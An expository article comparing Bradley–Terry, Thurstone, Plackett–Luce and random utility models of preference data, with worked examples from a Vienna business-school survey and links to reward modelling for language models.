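# Random utility, Thurstone and Plackett–Luce models compared with Bradley–Terry for preference data

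## Preference data and the models that turn it into scores

A probabilistic choice model describes mathematically how people choose among options when their choices vary. It uses counts of who preferred what to give each option a score and predict how often people would choose that option over others. Psychologists, economists and statisticians have applied such models to drinks, sounds, chess players and consumer demand, and AI developers now use them to train language models. Most of these models belong to four families. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models handle pairs, the Plackett–Luce model handles rankings, and the general random utility model includes the other three as special cases. Mixtures extend each family by combining several copies of one model.

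*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyzes a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six European business schools, two at a time, as places to spend a semester abroad. The comparisons among three of these schools form a small dataset of answers to a single question.

| Pair | Prefer first | No preference | Prefer second | Share for first, ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
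| London – Paris | 186 | 26 | 91 | 66% |
| Paris – Milan | 121 | 32 | 59 | 65% |
| London – Milan | 221 | 26 | 56 | 77% |

(Ninety-one students overlooked the Paris–Milan question by accident, so that row has only 212 answers.)

A model that puts the three schools on one scale can use the other two rows to predict how students would choose between London and Milan, even if nobody had asked them. In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds multiply. London beats Paris at odds of about 1.9 to 1 and Paris beats Milan at about 1.8 to 1, so London should beat Milan at about 3.5 to 1, or 78% of the time. The figure from the students' actual answers was 77%.

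Scores are appealing mainly because they require far fewer numbers than a table of pairwise probabilities. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a table for *n* options has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 free entries, while a single set of scores has *n* − 1. For a thousand options, that is 499,500 numbers against 999. Language model developers need this reduction even more, because nearly every answer a model will give is one that no person has compared with another. They also use the score as the reward, the number that training pushes the language model to increase.

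### Pairs, choices from a set, and rankings

People can report preferences in three main ways: comparing a pair of options, picking one from a larger set (which economists call a menu), or ranking all the options they are shown. *Efficient and Accurate Top-K Recovery from Choice Data* (Nguyen, 2022) places choices from a menu between pairs and full rankings, and small examples show what each step adds.

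Pairwise comparisons can fail to distinguish groups with different preferences. For example, half the people in one group might rank three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, while in a second group all six orders are equally common. Every pair splits 50–50 in both groups, but if we ask for a favourite out of the three, nobody in the first group picks B, while a third of the second group does. We also need choices from larger sets to see whether adding an option changes the relative standing of the existing ones.

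Rankings can contain information that choice percentages lack, even when the percentages cover every possible set of answers. Suppose half of one crowd ranks four answers A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. In a second crowd, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. The two crowds produce identical percentages for any set of answers we offer. But in the first crowd the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D, while in the second they prefer D to C. An analyst needs such links between preferences to find hidden groups among annotators (the people who supply the comparisons). Choice data would reveal the same links only if it recorded who made each choice.

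AI developers often discard this information. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that standard practice often converts rankings of several responses into pairs. A ranking of three responses becomes three pairs, and once the developer pools them with other people's pairs, the data no longer show that the three came from one ranking.

### Choice probability, utility and link function

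Textbook economics describes a consumer who always prefers one option to another. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) observes that researchers often have to replace this fixed preference with a *choice probability*, the probability that people choose one option from a stated set. For a pair, *P*(A, B) is the probability that they prefer A to B, so *P*(London, Paris) is about 0.66.

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, used these probabilities to define *utility*. By their definition, a utility scale exists if we can give every option a number such that a larger difference between two numbers always goes with a larger choice probability. They also assumed that no probability is exactly 0 or 1. Choices give information about the size of a difference only if people sometimes choose the other option. For example, people always take six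 cents over five cents and thousands of dollars over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so without this assumption the definition would make the two differences in utility equal, which Davidson and Marschak call "intuitively absurd".

The *link function* is the increasing curve *F* that turns a difference in utility into a choice probability:

$$P(A,B) = F(u_A - u_B), \qquad F(t) = 1 - F(-t).$$

The second condition only means that if London beats Paris 66% of the time, Paris beats London 34% of the time. A logistic curve for *F* gives the Bradley–Terry model, and a normal curve gives the simplest Thurstone model, Case V. Any model that uses the same fixed *F* for every pair is a *single-scale model*. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, the scores don't show whether people like the options. Cattelan notes that two people can make identical comparisons even if one likes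 every item and the other dislikes every item.

### Two meanings of "random utility"

In a random utility model, each time a person chooses, every option receives a random utility and the person takes the option with the highest one. *On ordinal utility* traces the idea to Jacob Marschak and to Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*. In the broad, original sense, the utilities may have any joint distribution, so some may vary more than others, and the utilities of two options may be correlated. Only the order of the utilities affects the choice. Ignoring ties, the model is therefore equivalent to a hidden probability distribution over all orderings of the options, as *Random ordering models and flow polytopes* describes it.

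Many machine-learning papers use "random utility model" in a much narrower sense, to mean a fixed score for each option plus noise drawn independently from the same distribution (i.i.d. noise). *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) adopts this usage and states that all random utility models satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, a consistency condition that the single-scale models also satisfy. The claim is true under this narrow definition but not for random utility models in general.

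A counterexample needs only three options. Suppose A's utility is always 0, B's is +1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4, and C's is −1 with probability 0.6 and +2 with probability 0.4, all drawn independently. B then beats A 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and C beats B 64% of the time. The preferences form a cycle even though the noise is independent and differs between options only in shape. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) examines whether analysts can learn such models efficiently from data.

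The ambiguity of "random utility" affects how we should read results. Chawla and colleagues test repeated choices by seven open-weight language models against what they call a generic random utility null model, and reject it in nearly all cases. Their null model covers only random utility models with independent, identically distributed noise. The mixture of Bradley–Terry components they propose instead is itself a random utility model in the broad sense. Nguyen avoids the ambiguity by writing "IID-RUM" for the narrow class. From here on, we use "random utility" in the broad sense.

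### One person who wavers, several people who disagree

The 66% for London over Paris could arise in two ways. Each student might waver, picking London about two times in three if asked repeatedly, or about two-thirds of the students might always pick London and the rest always pick Paris. Telling these cases apart requires at least two answers from each student. Waverers would repeat their first answer only about 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²), while students with settled opinions would repeat it every time. Most real groups presumably contain both kinds of people.

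Davidson and Marschak began from the observation that a person does not always choose the same way, even when the circumstances seem the same. Halpern and colleagues instead define the choice probability over people, as the probability that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one response to another. They add that ordinary reward training treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy readings of a shared truth. Many developers go further and reduce each pair to its majority label before fitting a model, which removes the difference between a 66% preference and a 99% preference.

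The same distribution over orderings can describe a population in which each person holds one order or a single chooser who draws a new order every time, so the source of the variation can't be determined from the distribution alone. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* applies the single-chooser reading to people, animals and language models. Similarly, Chawla and colleagues put each pair to the same language model many times, in four wordings and both presentation orders. All the variation is therefore within one chooser, but they still describe it as several competing orderings.

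Collecting more answers from the same people averages out each person's wavering but does not reduce the disagreement between people. Several answers from one person are also not independent evidence, a problem that Cattelan discusses through much of her review. The Vienna students each answered nearly all fifteen comparisons, so their London–Paris and London–Milan answers do not count as 606 independent opinions.

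### Three grades of stochastic transitivity

Ordinary transitivity requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. With probabilities the requirement comes in three strengths, which differ in how often A must beat C. All three apply when A beats B and B beats C at least half the time. The weak form then asks that A beat C at least half the time, the moderate form that A do so at least as often as the smaller of the two rates, and the strong form at least as often as the larger. Take *P*(A, B) = 0.70 and *P*(B, C) = 0.60:

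| *P*(A, C) | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | Strong | At or above 0.70 |
| 0.65 | Moderate, not strong | At or above 0.60, below 0.70 |
| 0.55 | Weak, not moderate | At or above 0.50, below 0.60 |
| 0.45 | None | C beats A, so the three form a cycle |

A triple that meets a stronger grade meets the weaker ones too. The three schools, at 66%, 65% and 77%, are strongly transitive.

Every single-scale model implies the strong form of stochastic transitivity. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains why. When A, B and C lie in order on a line, the distance from A to C is at least as long as the distance from A to B or from B to C, and an increasing link function gives the longer distance at least as high a probability. Models with independent, identically distributed noise also imply the strong form, because the difference between two noise terms has the same distribution for every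 pair, which amounts to a single link function. Choosing a particular link function adds a stricter requirement. If A is preferred to B with probability 0.70 and B to C with probability 0.60, the strong form requires a probability of at least 0.70 for A over C, while Bradley–Terry requires it to be about 0.78.

In the second row of the table, B beats C 60% of the time, but B beats A only 30% of the time, while C beats A 35% of the time. So C loses to B head to head but does better than B against A, and no single score per option can express both facts. Davidson and Marschak proved that the strong form holds if and only if the option that wins head to head also does at least as well against every third option, which rules out this pattern.

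People often violate the strong form. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues that found ample evidence of people violating the strong form but little of them violating the weak one. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) also describes the strong form as refuted by numerous experiments. The strong form is still useful to statisticians because it makes choice probabilities easier to estimate. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that under the strong form, the error in an estimated table of choice probabilities shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of options, while the moderate and weak forms on their own do not allow meaningful estimation. A model that drops the strong form therefore needs some other structure in its place.

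*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* points out that weak transitivity and a hidden distribution over consistent orderings do not imply each other. The cyclic last row of the table violates weak transitivity but is compatible with such a distribution. Conversely, probabilities of 0.90 for A over B, 0.90 for B over C and 0.60 for A over C satisfy weak transitivity, but no random utility model can produce them. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 90% prefer B to C, then at least 80% hold both preferences, and anyone with a consistent ordering who holds both must also prefer A to C.

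### From comparisons to a trained language model

The standard method for training on such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Halpern and colleagues describe. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. A neural network called the reward model scores each response, and training adjusts the network to lower the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻))), summed over all comparisons, where *r*⁺ is the score of the preferred response and *r*⁻ the score of the other. The loss is small when the preferred response scores far above the other and large when the order is wrong. Minimising it is the same as fitting a Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood. Because the network takes text as input, it can score prompts and responses that no annotator saw, as Fang and colleagues note. The developer then trains the language model (the policy) to produce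 responses with high reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. At the theoretical optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(*βr*), where *β* sets how strongly training favours high reward. This stage can amplify small errors in the scores. A 66–34 split corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.65, and with *β* at 5 that gap multiplies the relative odds of the two responses by about 26.

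### The choice patterns that separate the families

- Comparisons that waver but line up on one scale, as with the three schools.
- Rankings of several answers, where the odds between two answers may or may not stay fixed as others come and go (Luce's choice axiom requires that they do).
- Near-identical answers that take choices mainly from each other, and judgements that rise and fall together.
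- An answer that people choose more often once a particular third answer stands beside it, which breaks the condition called regularity.
- Majorities that run in a circle although each person has a consistent order.
- A single person whose own choices run in a circle.
- Two hidden groups of annotators with different tastes, whose pooled comparisons resemble those of one hesitant group.

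## Noisy comparisons on one scale: Thurstone and Bradley–Terry

Suppose people choose answer A over answer B 73.1% of the time, and B over C just as often. If the choices reflect one ranking plus noise, A should beat C more often than that, since A is two steps above C. Thurstone's Case V predicts a rate of 89.1% and Bradley–Terry predicts 88.1%. The models describe the noise differently, but it takes thousands of comparisons to tell their predictions apart.

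### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone published his model in 1927. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, began with an observer who compares the same two weights or handwriting samples many times and does not always give the same answer. He inferred that a sample makes a slightly different impression at each look, and that the observer picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions of each sample follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, then

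$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}.$$

Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the average impressions, which serve as the scores. Each *σ* measures how widely the impressions of one sample spread, and *r* is the correlation between the two impressions in the same judgement. The remaining term, *x*₁₂, is the observed choice rate converted into standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the two impressions. We can therefore also write the law as a choice probability, with Φ for the cumulative normal curve:

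$$P(1,2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{S_1 - S_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\sigma_1\sigma_2}}\right).$$

Thurstone gave two reasons why *r* might differ from zero. An observer in a generous mood overrates both samples, which makes *r* positive. But an unusually fine sample can make its neighbour look worse, which makes *r* negative.

The spreads also matter, because equal choice rates don't imply equal distances unless the spreads are equal. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three specimens. The impressions of B spread 1.5 times as widely as those of A, and the impressions of C spread 1.5 times as widely as those of B. B is one unit above A and C is one and a half units above B, yet observers prefer B to A and C to B equally often, 71% of the time.

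If every pair has its own correlation, the general law always has more unknowns than there are choice rates. Thurstone therefore described five cases that simplify the law step by step.

| Case | Assumption it adds | Unknowns for *n* options |
|---|---|---|
| I | One observer, with the same correlation for every pair | 2*n* − 1 |
| II | A group of observers, each judging every pair once | 2*n* − 1 |
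| III | The correlation is zero | 2*n* − 2 |
| IV | The spreads differ only slightly, which makes the equation linear | 2*n* − 2 |
| V | The spreads are equal | *n* − 1 |

Case I needs at least five options, which give ten choice rates to estimate nine unknowns. Thurstone considered it safe to extend the model from one judge to a group, as Case II does, as long as the group is not "split in some curious way with prejudices" about parts of a specimen. He recommended Case V only for rather coarse scaling, warned against assuming equal spreads without testing them, and expected Case IV to be the most useful. Statisticians instead settled on Case V, and Cattelan and others call its formula "the Thurstone model" for pairs.

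Critics objected that nobody could test the assumption of normal impressions. Adams and Messick, in *An Axiomatization of Thurstone's Successive Intervals and Paired Comparisons Scaling Models*, quote the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who called it "a rope trick for climbing the hierarchy of scales". The objection is right for two options, because some difference in scores will reproduce any choice rate. With three options, two of the rates determine the scores and the third tests the assumption, and with six options there are ten such tests.

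Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, showed that no independent, identically distributed noise other than the normal can reproduce all of Case V's predictions for pairs. Thurstone had taken this for granted in 1927, but the proof relies on a theorem from 1936. By contrast, several kinds of noise can produce Bradley–Terry's predictions for pairs, including Gumbel noise, which matters for rankings.

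### The Bradley–Terry formula

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley–Terry model in 1929 as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, independently rediscovered it in 1952. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) tell this history in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* and note that chess still uses a close relative, the Elo rating system.

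Each option has a positive weight *w*, which Zermelo called its playing strength, and it wins in proportion to that weight:

$$P(A,B) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B}.$$

If A, B and C have weights of 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then A beats B 73.1% of the time, B beats C 73.1% of the time, and A beats C 7.39/8.39 = 88.1% of the time. Taking logarithms, *u* = log *w*, turns the weights into scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the formula becomes

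$$P(A,B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}.$$

This is the logistic form. A gap of 1 always means 73.1%, wherever on the scale it falls.

The Bradley–Terry formula has no explicit noise term, but *A Continuum of Paired Comparisons Models* (Stern, 1990) connects it to Thurstone's model. Suppose two players score points at random moments, each at their own average rate, and the first to reach *r* points wins. If *r* is 1, the first point decides the match, and each player's chance of winning is their share of the combined scoring rate, as in Bradley–Terry. As *r* grows, the time to reach the target becomes a sum of many random waits, so its distribution approaches the normal curve and the model approaches Thurstone's. Each value of *r* in between gives a different link function.

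### Why a single scale implies strong transitivity

Equal spreads make the square root in Thurstone's law the same for every pair, so Case V, like Bradley–Terry, uses one link function *F* for all pairs. The argument from distances on a line therefore covers both models. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then *u*_A − *u*_B ≥ 0 and *u*_B − *u*_C ≥ 0, since *F* is increasing and equals ½ at zero. The gap between A and C is the sum of these two gaps, so it is at least as large as either, and A beats C at least as often as A beats B or B beats C.

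The proof doesn't depend on the shape of *F*, so it also covers every link in Stern's family. But it requires the same *F* for every pair, and under Thurstone's general law *F* can differ between pairs. For example, if A, B and C have average impressions of 1, 0.2 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 2 and no correlation, then A beats B 87% of the time and B beats C 54% of the time. Strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 87% of the time, but A does so only 69% of the time, because C's impression varies widely and is sometimes very strong.

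### How many comparisons it takes to tell them apart

Bradley–Terry and Case V combine the steps of a chain differently. In Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, as with the three schools, so two steps at 2.72 to 1 (73.1%) give 7.39 to 1 (88.1%). In Case V the distances between options add, measured in standard deviations. A 73.1% win rate corresponds to a distance of 0.616, so two steps give 1.232, or 89.1%. We can extend the chain with more options, each losing to the one before it 73.1% of the time, and ask how often the top option beats the bottom one.

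| Steps from top to bottom | Bradley–Terry | Case V | Comparisons needed to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | – |
| 2 | 88.1% | 89.1% | about 7,700 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% | about 1,400 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 99.3% | about 900 |

The last column gives the number of comparisons between top and bottom needed to reject Bradley–Terry at the 5% level with 80% probability if Case V is true. These counts apply when we know the one-step rate exactly. If we also have to estimate that rate, we need around 16,000 comparisons on each of the three pairs for the two-step test.

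The four-step test is easier because upsets are rare and the models predict different rates for them. Bradley–Terry predicts that the bottom option will win about 18 times in 1,000, while Case V predicts about 7. Very lopsided pairs are therefore the place to look for a difference in principle, but few people would pay for 900 judgements on a pair when nearly all of them will be the same.

Statisticians who compared the two curves in other settings reached a similar view. Giles (2016), in *choosing between logit and probit models*, describes work by Chambers and Cox (1967), who tested the logistic curve as the null hypothesis against the normal curve, and then the reverse. Their simulations showed that these tests need relatively large samples to have much power.

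### Both links fitted to the same comparisons

Cattelan fitted Case V to all fifteen pairs of business schools in the Vienna survey, counting a tie as half a win for each school and setting Stockholm's score to zero. For direct comparison, the right-hand column shows a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the same counts in the same way.

| School | Case V score | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|
| London | 0.982 | 1.60 |
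| Paris | 0.561 | 0.91 |
| Barcelona | 0.333 | 0.54 |
| St. Gallen | 0.325 | 0.53 |
| Milan | 0.240 | 0.39 |
| Stockholm | 0 | 0 |

Both models give the same order, and every Bradley–Terry score is about 1.62 times the corresponding Case V score. Their predictions differ most for London against Stockholm, where Bradley–Terry predicts 83.2% and Case V predicts 83.7%, while the observed share was 85.6%. Over all fifteen pairs, both models miss the observed share by about 1.4 percentage points on average, which is much larger than any difference between their predictions.

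Dawkins (1969) proposed a threshold model of choice whose link function is the Laplace curve, so its noise distribution has a sharp peak. For our chain it predicts 85.5% after two steps and 95.8% after four, which is further from Bradley–Terry than Case V is. Yet Yellott reports that all three models fit Dawkins's large collection of pairwise data very well. He gives no fit statistics, so this is weaker evidence than the Vienna counts. Hamilton and colleagues likewise describe fitted Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models as usually very similar.

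### What the comparisons determine

Only differences between scores matter, so an analyst has to choose the zero point. The usual choices are to set one option's score to zero, as Cattelan did with Stockholm, or to make the scores sum to zero.

The unit is also a convention. If we double every score and double the noise, every choice stays the same. Thurstone used the spread of a single option's impressions as his unit, so his equation for Case V is *S*₁ − *S*₂ = 1.4142*x*₁₂. Cattelan used the spread of the difference between two options, which makes her gaps smaller by a factor of 1.4142. In the logistic formula, the slope fixes the unit. None of these units measures how strongly people feel. A large gap in scores means only that people choose consistently, and annotators who sometimes click at random will shrink all the gaps.

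Yellott proved that choices also can't reveal a correlation that is the same for every pair of options. Such a correlation amounts to adding the same random quantity to every option's utility, like the generous mood of Thurstone's observer. That quantity cancels when the observer compares two options, whether or not it is normally distributed.

Scores are comparable only if the comparisons connect the options. If one survey compares only teas and another only coffees, no amount of data will rank a tea against a coffee. At least one drink has to appear in both surveys. Reward training has an extreme version of this problem. As Fang and colleagues describe the setup, annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt would leave every predicted choice unchanged. The comparisons do not determine whether a good answer to one question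 deserves a higher reward than a good answer to another. Any such difference in a trained reward model comes from the network and its training procedure.

Finite scores require slightly more than a connected set. If A wins all ten of its comparisons, raising A's score always makes the data more likely, so the score has no finite estimate. Ford (1957) gave the exact condition, which is that however we divide the options into two groups, each group must contain an option that has beaten one in the other. When the data fail this condition, analysts can add a penalty for extreme scores, one of the remedies Cattelan lists.

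### Why the logistic curve won

People often give convexity as a reason to use the logistic curve. The logistic loss is convex in the scores, meaning that it has no false minimum in which an algorithm could get stuck. But the normal curve gives a convex loss as well, so convexity can't explain the preference. (Neither loss is convex in the weights of a neural network, which is what developers actually adjust.)

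The logistic curve is easier to compute because its formula needs one exponential, while the normal curve has no closed form. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores also make each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. London, for example, won 1,138 of its 1,515 comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, and the fitted model expects 1,138. Fitting Bradley–Terry requires only each option's total wins and the number of times each pair was compared. Bühlmann and Huber (1963) showed that requiring this property leads to Bradley–Terry, as Hamilton and colleagues recount. Case V doesn't have it, so an analyst has to keep the full table of results. For choices among more than two options, the logistic approach still gives a simple formula, while the normal one requires an integral.

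Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, add that the heavier tails of the logistic distribution fit real data better. The Vienna data don't support this, since Case V fits the most lopsided pair slightly better. But the tails affect how much labelling mistakes change the fit. Suppose an annotator mistakenly prefers the worse of two answers that are eight of our steps apart. The logistic loss for that label is 8.0, while the normal loss is 14.7 and grows with the square of the gap. A few wrong clicks on obvious pairs can therefore shift a normal fit more than a logistic one. I expect this to matter more for large, carelessly labelled datasets than for a classroom survey.

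### Ties

Neither formula leaves any probability for "no preference". Splitting ties, as in the Vienna fits, treats a pair that everyone calls equal like a pair that divides people into two equal camps. Two extensions of Bradley–Terry handle ties explicitly. Rao and Kupper (1967) assume that a judge reports a tie whenever the noisy difference between the options falls below a threshold. With *ν* ≥ 1 setting the size of the threshold,

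$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + \nu w_B}, \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{w_B}{\nu w_A + w_B},$$

and a tie takes up the remaining probability. Davidson (1970) instead gives the tie a weight of its own, which depends on the two options:

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\sqrt{w_A w_B}}{w_A + w_B + \nu\sqrt{w_A w_B}}.$$

Under Davidson's model, the odds of A winning rather than losing remain *w*_A to *w*_B, however common ties are. Under Rao and Kupper's model, these odds become more lopsided as the threshold rises. Both models make ties most likely between options of equal strength.

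Cattelan fitted the normal counterpart of the threshold model to the Vienna data. The scores changed little, with London's rising from 0.982 to 0.998. But a single threshold describes the ties poorly. St. Gallen and Milan both score close to Barcelona, so the model predicts that about 12% of students will express no preference in each comparison with Barcelona. The actual figures were 8% for St. Gallen and 22% for Milan.

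Ameli and colleagues found the same weakness on a much larger scale in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Both models had errors above 10% on ties when they used one tie parameter for all pairs. Letting the parameter vary between pairs, while limiting the number of extra parameters, reduced the error in fitting ties by two orders of magnitude.

Ties can also help in training. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Standard DPO assumes Bradley–Terry, and adding tied pairs to its data worsened performance in translation and summarization. When they replaced Bradley–Terry with either of the two tie models, they could add the same pairs without that loss, and also measured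 gains over standard DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning.

### What changes with the link

The choice between the logistic and normal curves rarely affects the order of the options. Both fits recover the true order if a single-scale model is true and every pair is compared the same, sufficiently large number of times, because giving the higher score to the option that does better against all the others always raises the likelihood. With few comparisons, or very uneven numbers of them, the two fits may order nearly tied options differently.

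The choice of curve can affect the sizes of the gaps, which matter if the scores become rewards. If we scale both models so that a 73.1% preference rate means a gap of 1, a chain of 73.1% steps gives the same scores under either curve. The scores diverge when annotators are almost unanimous about a pair. A rate of 99.9% means a gap of 6.9 under Bradley–Terry and 5.0 under Case V. At the theoretical optimum of reward training, with *β* at 1, the first gap multiplies the relative odds of the two responses by about 1,000 and the second by about 150. Few datasets contain enough repeated judgements of one pair to establish a rate of 99.9%, so the developer's choice of curve largely determines this difference.

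No choice of link lets a single-scale model fit data that break strong transitivity. If A beat C only 65% of the time in our example, every link would fail, because each requires at least 73.1%. About 250 comparisons of A with C would usually be enough to detect that failure, against the 7,700 needed to choose between the two links. A developer who is unsure about the model would therefore learn more from testing whether a single scale fits than from comparing links. If the data fail that test, Bradley–Terry will still return scores, but their meaning will depend on which pairs the annotators saw.

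## Ranking several answers at once: Plackett–Luce and Luce's choice axiom

Suppose annotators compare three answers in pairs. They prefer A to B two-thirds of the time, B to C two-thirds of the time, and A to C four-fifths of the time. Bradley–Terry reproduces these rates exactly with weights of 4, 2 and 1. But the rates don't determine how often an annotator who ranks all three answers at once will order them A, C, B. Random utility models that match all three rates can give any figure from 13.3% to 33.3%. The Plackett–Luce model gives 19.0%, based on an assumption about how people's choices change when an option is removed.

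### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist Duncan Luce stated the assumption in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959). As Hamilton and colleagues explain, Luce thought of many choices as happening in stages, where a person first narrows the full set *T* to a smaller set *S* and then picks from *S*. In a complicated decision the result may depend on which smaller set the person passes through. In a simple decision, Luce argued, it should not. The probability of choosing option *i* from *T* is then the probability that the choice falls somewhere in *S*, times the probability of choosing *i* from *S* alone. Rearranged, this is the choice axiom:

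$$P_S(i) = \frac{P_T(i)}{\sum_{k \in S} P_T(k)}.$$

If we write the same equation for another option *j* in *S* and divide, the sum cancels and leaves *P*_S(*i*)/*P*_S(*j*) = *P*_T(*i*)/*P*_T(*j*). So the odds between two options are the same in every set that contains both. When C joins A and B in our example, A falls from 66.7% to 57.1% and B from 33.3% to 28.6%, but each loses one-seventh of its share, so the odds stay at 2 to 1.

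Fixed weights follow almost immediately. Give each option a weight equal to its probability of being the favourite in the full set, *w*_i = *P*_T(*i*). The axiom then becomes

$$P_S(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{k \in S} w_k}$$

for every set *S*. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, and any set of positive weights produces probabilities that satisfy the axiom. If *S* is a pair, the formula is Bradley–Terry.

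The axiom is a much stronger claim than Bradley–Terry because it covers sets of every size. Ten options have 4,097 free choice probabilities across all possible sets, and the axiom reduces these to nine. It often fails, most clearly when two options are nearly identical. Fang and colleagues note that analysts keep using it largely because it makes the mathematics tractable.

### The Plackett–Luce formula

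Luce's axiom is about picking one option and has no consequences for rankings until we add an assumption about how people produce them. Bamber, Goodman and Nguyen, in *A new axiomatization of Luce’s model of choice and ranking*, call Luce's own addition the Ranking Postulate. A person picks the best of all the options, then the best of those left, and so on, and each choice has the same probability as if the remaining options had been the whole set from the start. The probability of a ranking is then a product of choice probabilities:

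$$P(i_1 \succ i_2 \succ \cdots \succ i_K) = \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{w_{i_j}}{w_{i_j} + w_{i_{j+1}} + \cdots + w_{i_K}}.$$

Robin Plackett published the formula in *The Analysis of Permutations* (1975), which is why the model carries both his name and Luce's. For the ranking A, C, B, the annotator picks A from all three with probability 4/7 and then C over B with probability 1/3, so the ranking has probability 4/21, or 0.190. If annotators report only their top few answers, we stop multiplying after that many choices.

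Chatterjee, Diaconis and Kim (2023), in *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library*, describe the Plackett–Luce model as drawing weighted balls from an urn one at a time without replacement, where each remaining ball comes out with probability proportional to its weight. To find out whether A ranks above B, we can ignore every draw until one of the two comes out. That ball is A with probability *w*_A/(*w*_A + *w*_B), which is exactly the Bradley–Terry probability, however many other answers the annotator ranked at the same time.

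Ragain and Ugander (2019), in *Choosing to Rank*, tested how well Plackett–Luce predicts real rankings of sushi, election candidates, racing drivers and search results. They compared it with two models that also build a ranking by choosing repeatedly from the top, but in which the odds between two options can depend on what else remains. These models predicted held-out rankings better than Plackett–Luce did. They did about as well as Plackett–Luce for the top position, and most of the gain came from the positions just below it. So a single set of fixed weights describes people's first choices reasonably well but not how they order the rest.

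### The same model from Gumbel noise

Plackett–Luce is also a random utility model. To see this, give each answer an alarm clock that rings after a random wait. The probability that answer *i*'s clock is still silent at time *t* is exp(−*w*_i *t*), so answers with larger weights tend to ring sooner. The probability that A's clock rings first is

$$\int_0^\infty w_A e^{-w_A t}\, e^{-w_B t}\, e^{-w_C t}\, dt = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B + w_C},$$

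which is Luce's formula. Waits of this kind (exponential waits) have no memory. Once A has rung, the remaining waits for B and C have the same distributions as they had at the start, so B comes next with probability *w*_B/(*w*_B + *w*_C). The order in which the clocks ring therefore follows Plackett–Luce.

We can write each wait as *Y*_i/*w*_i, where the *Y*_i are independent exponential waits with an average of 1. Taking minus the logarithm reverses the order, so that the earliest ring has the highest value, and turns the waits into utilities:

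$$U_i = \log w_i - \log Y_i = u_i + G_i, \qquad P(G_i \le x) = \exp(-e^{-x}).$$

The noise *G* has a Gumbel distribution (also called double exponential), which is bell-shaped with a longer tail on the right. According to Yellott, Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley were the first to show that Gumbel noise leads to Luce's axiom.

### Yellott's uniqueness theorem

Yellott settled in 1977 whether any other noise would do. His theorem applies under these conditions:

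- Each option's utility is a fixed score plus noise, and the noise terms are independent and identically distributed.
- The difference between two noise terms has a continuous distribution function that rises strictly along the whole line, so a larger gap in scores always means a larger choice probability and no probability is 0 or 1.
- There are at least three options, and we know the choice probabilities for every set that can be formed from them.

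Under these conditions, the model produces exactly the probabilities that Luce's axiom allows if and only if the noise is Gumbel, with *F*(*x*) = exp(−*e*^(−(*ax*+*b*))) and *a* > 0. The constants *a* and *b* only set the unit and the zero point. Independence is essential because noise that all the options share, like the generous mood of Thurstone's observer, can't be detected from choices.

Paired comparisons can't identify the noise as Gumbel, because Bradley–Terry only requires the difference between two noise terms to be logistic. Gumbel noise with its sign reversed gives the same distribution of differences. So does a distribution unrelated to either, which R. G. Laha constructed in 1964. Its formula fills a page, and Yellott considers it an unlikely basis for a theory of choice.

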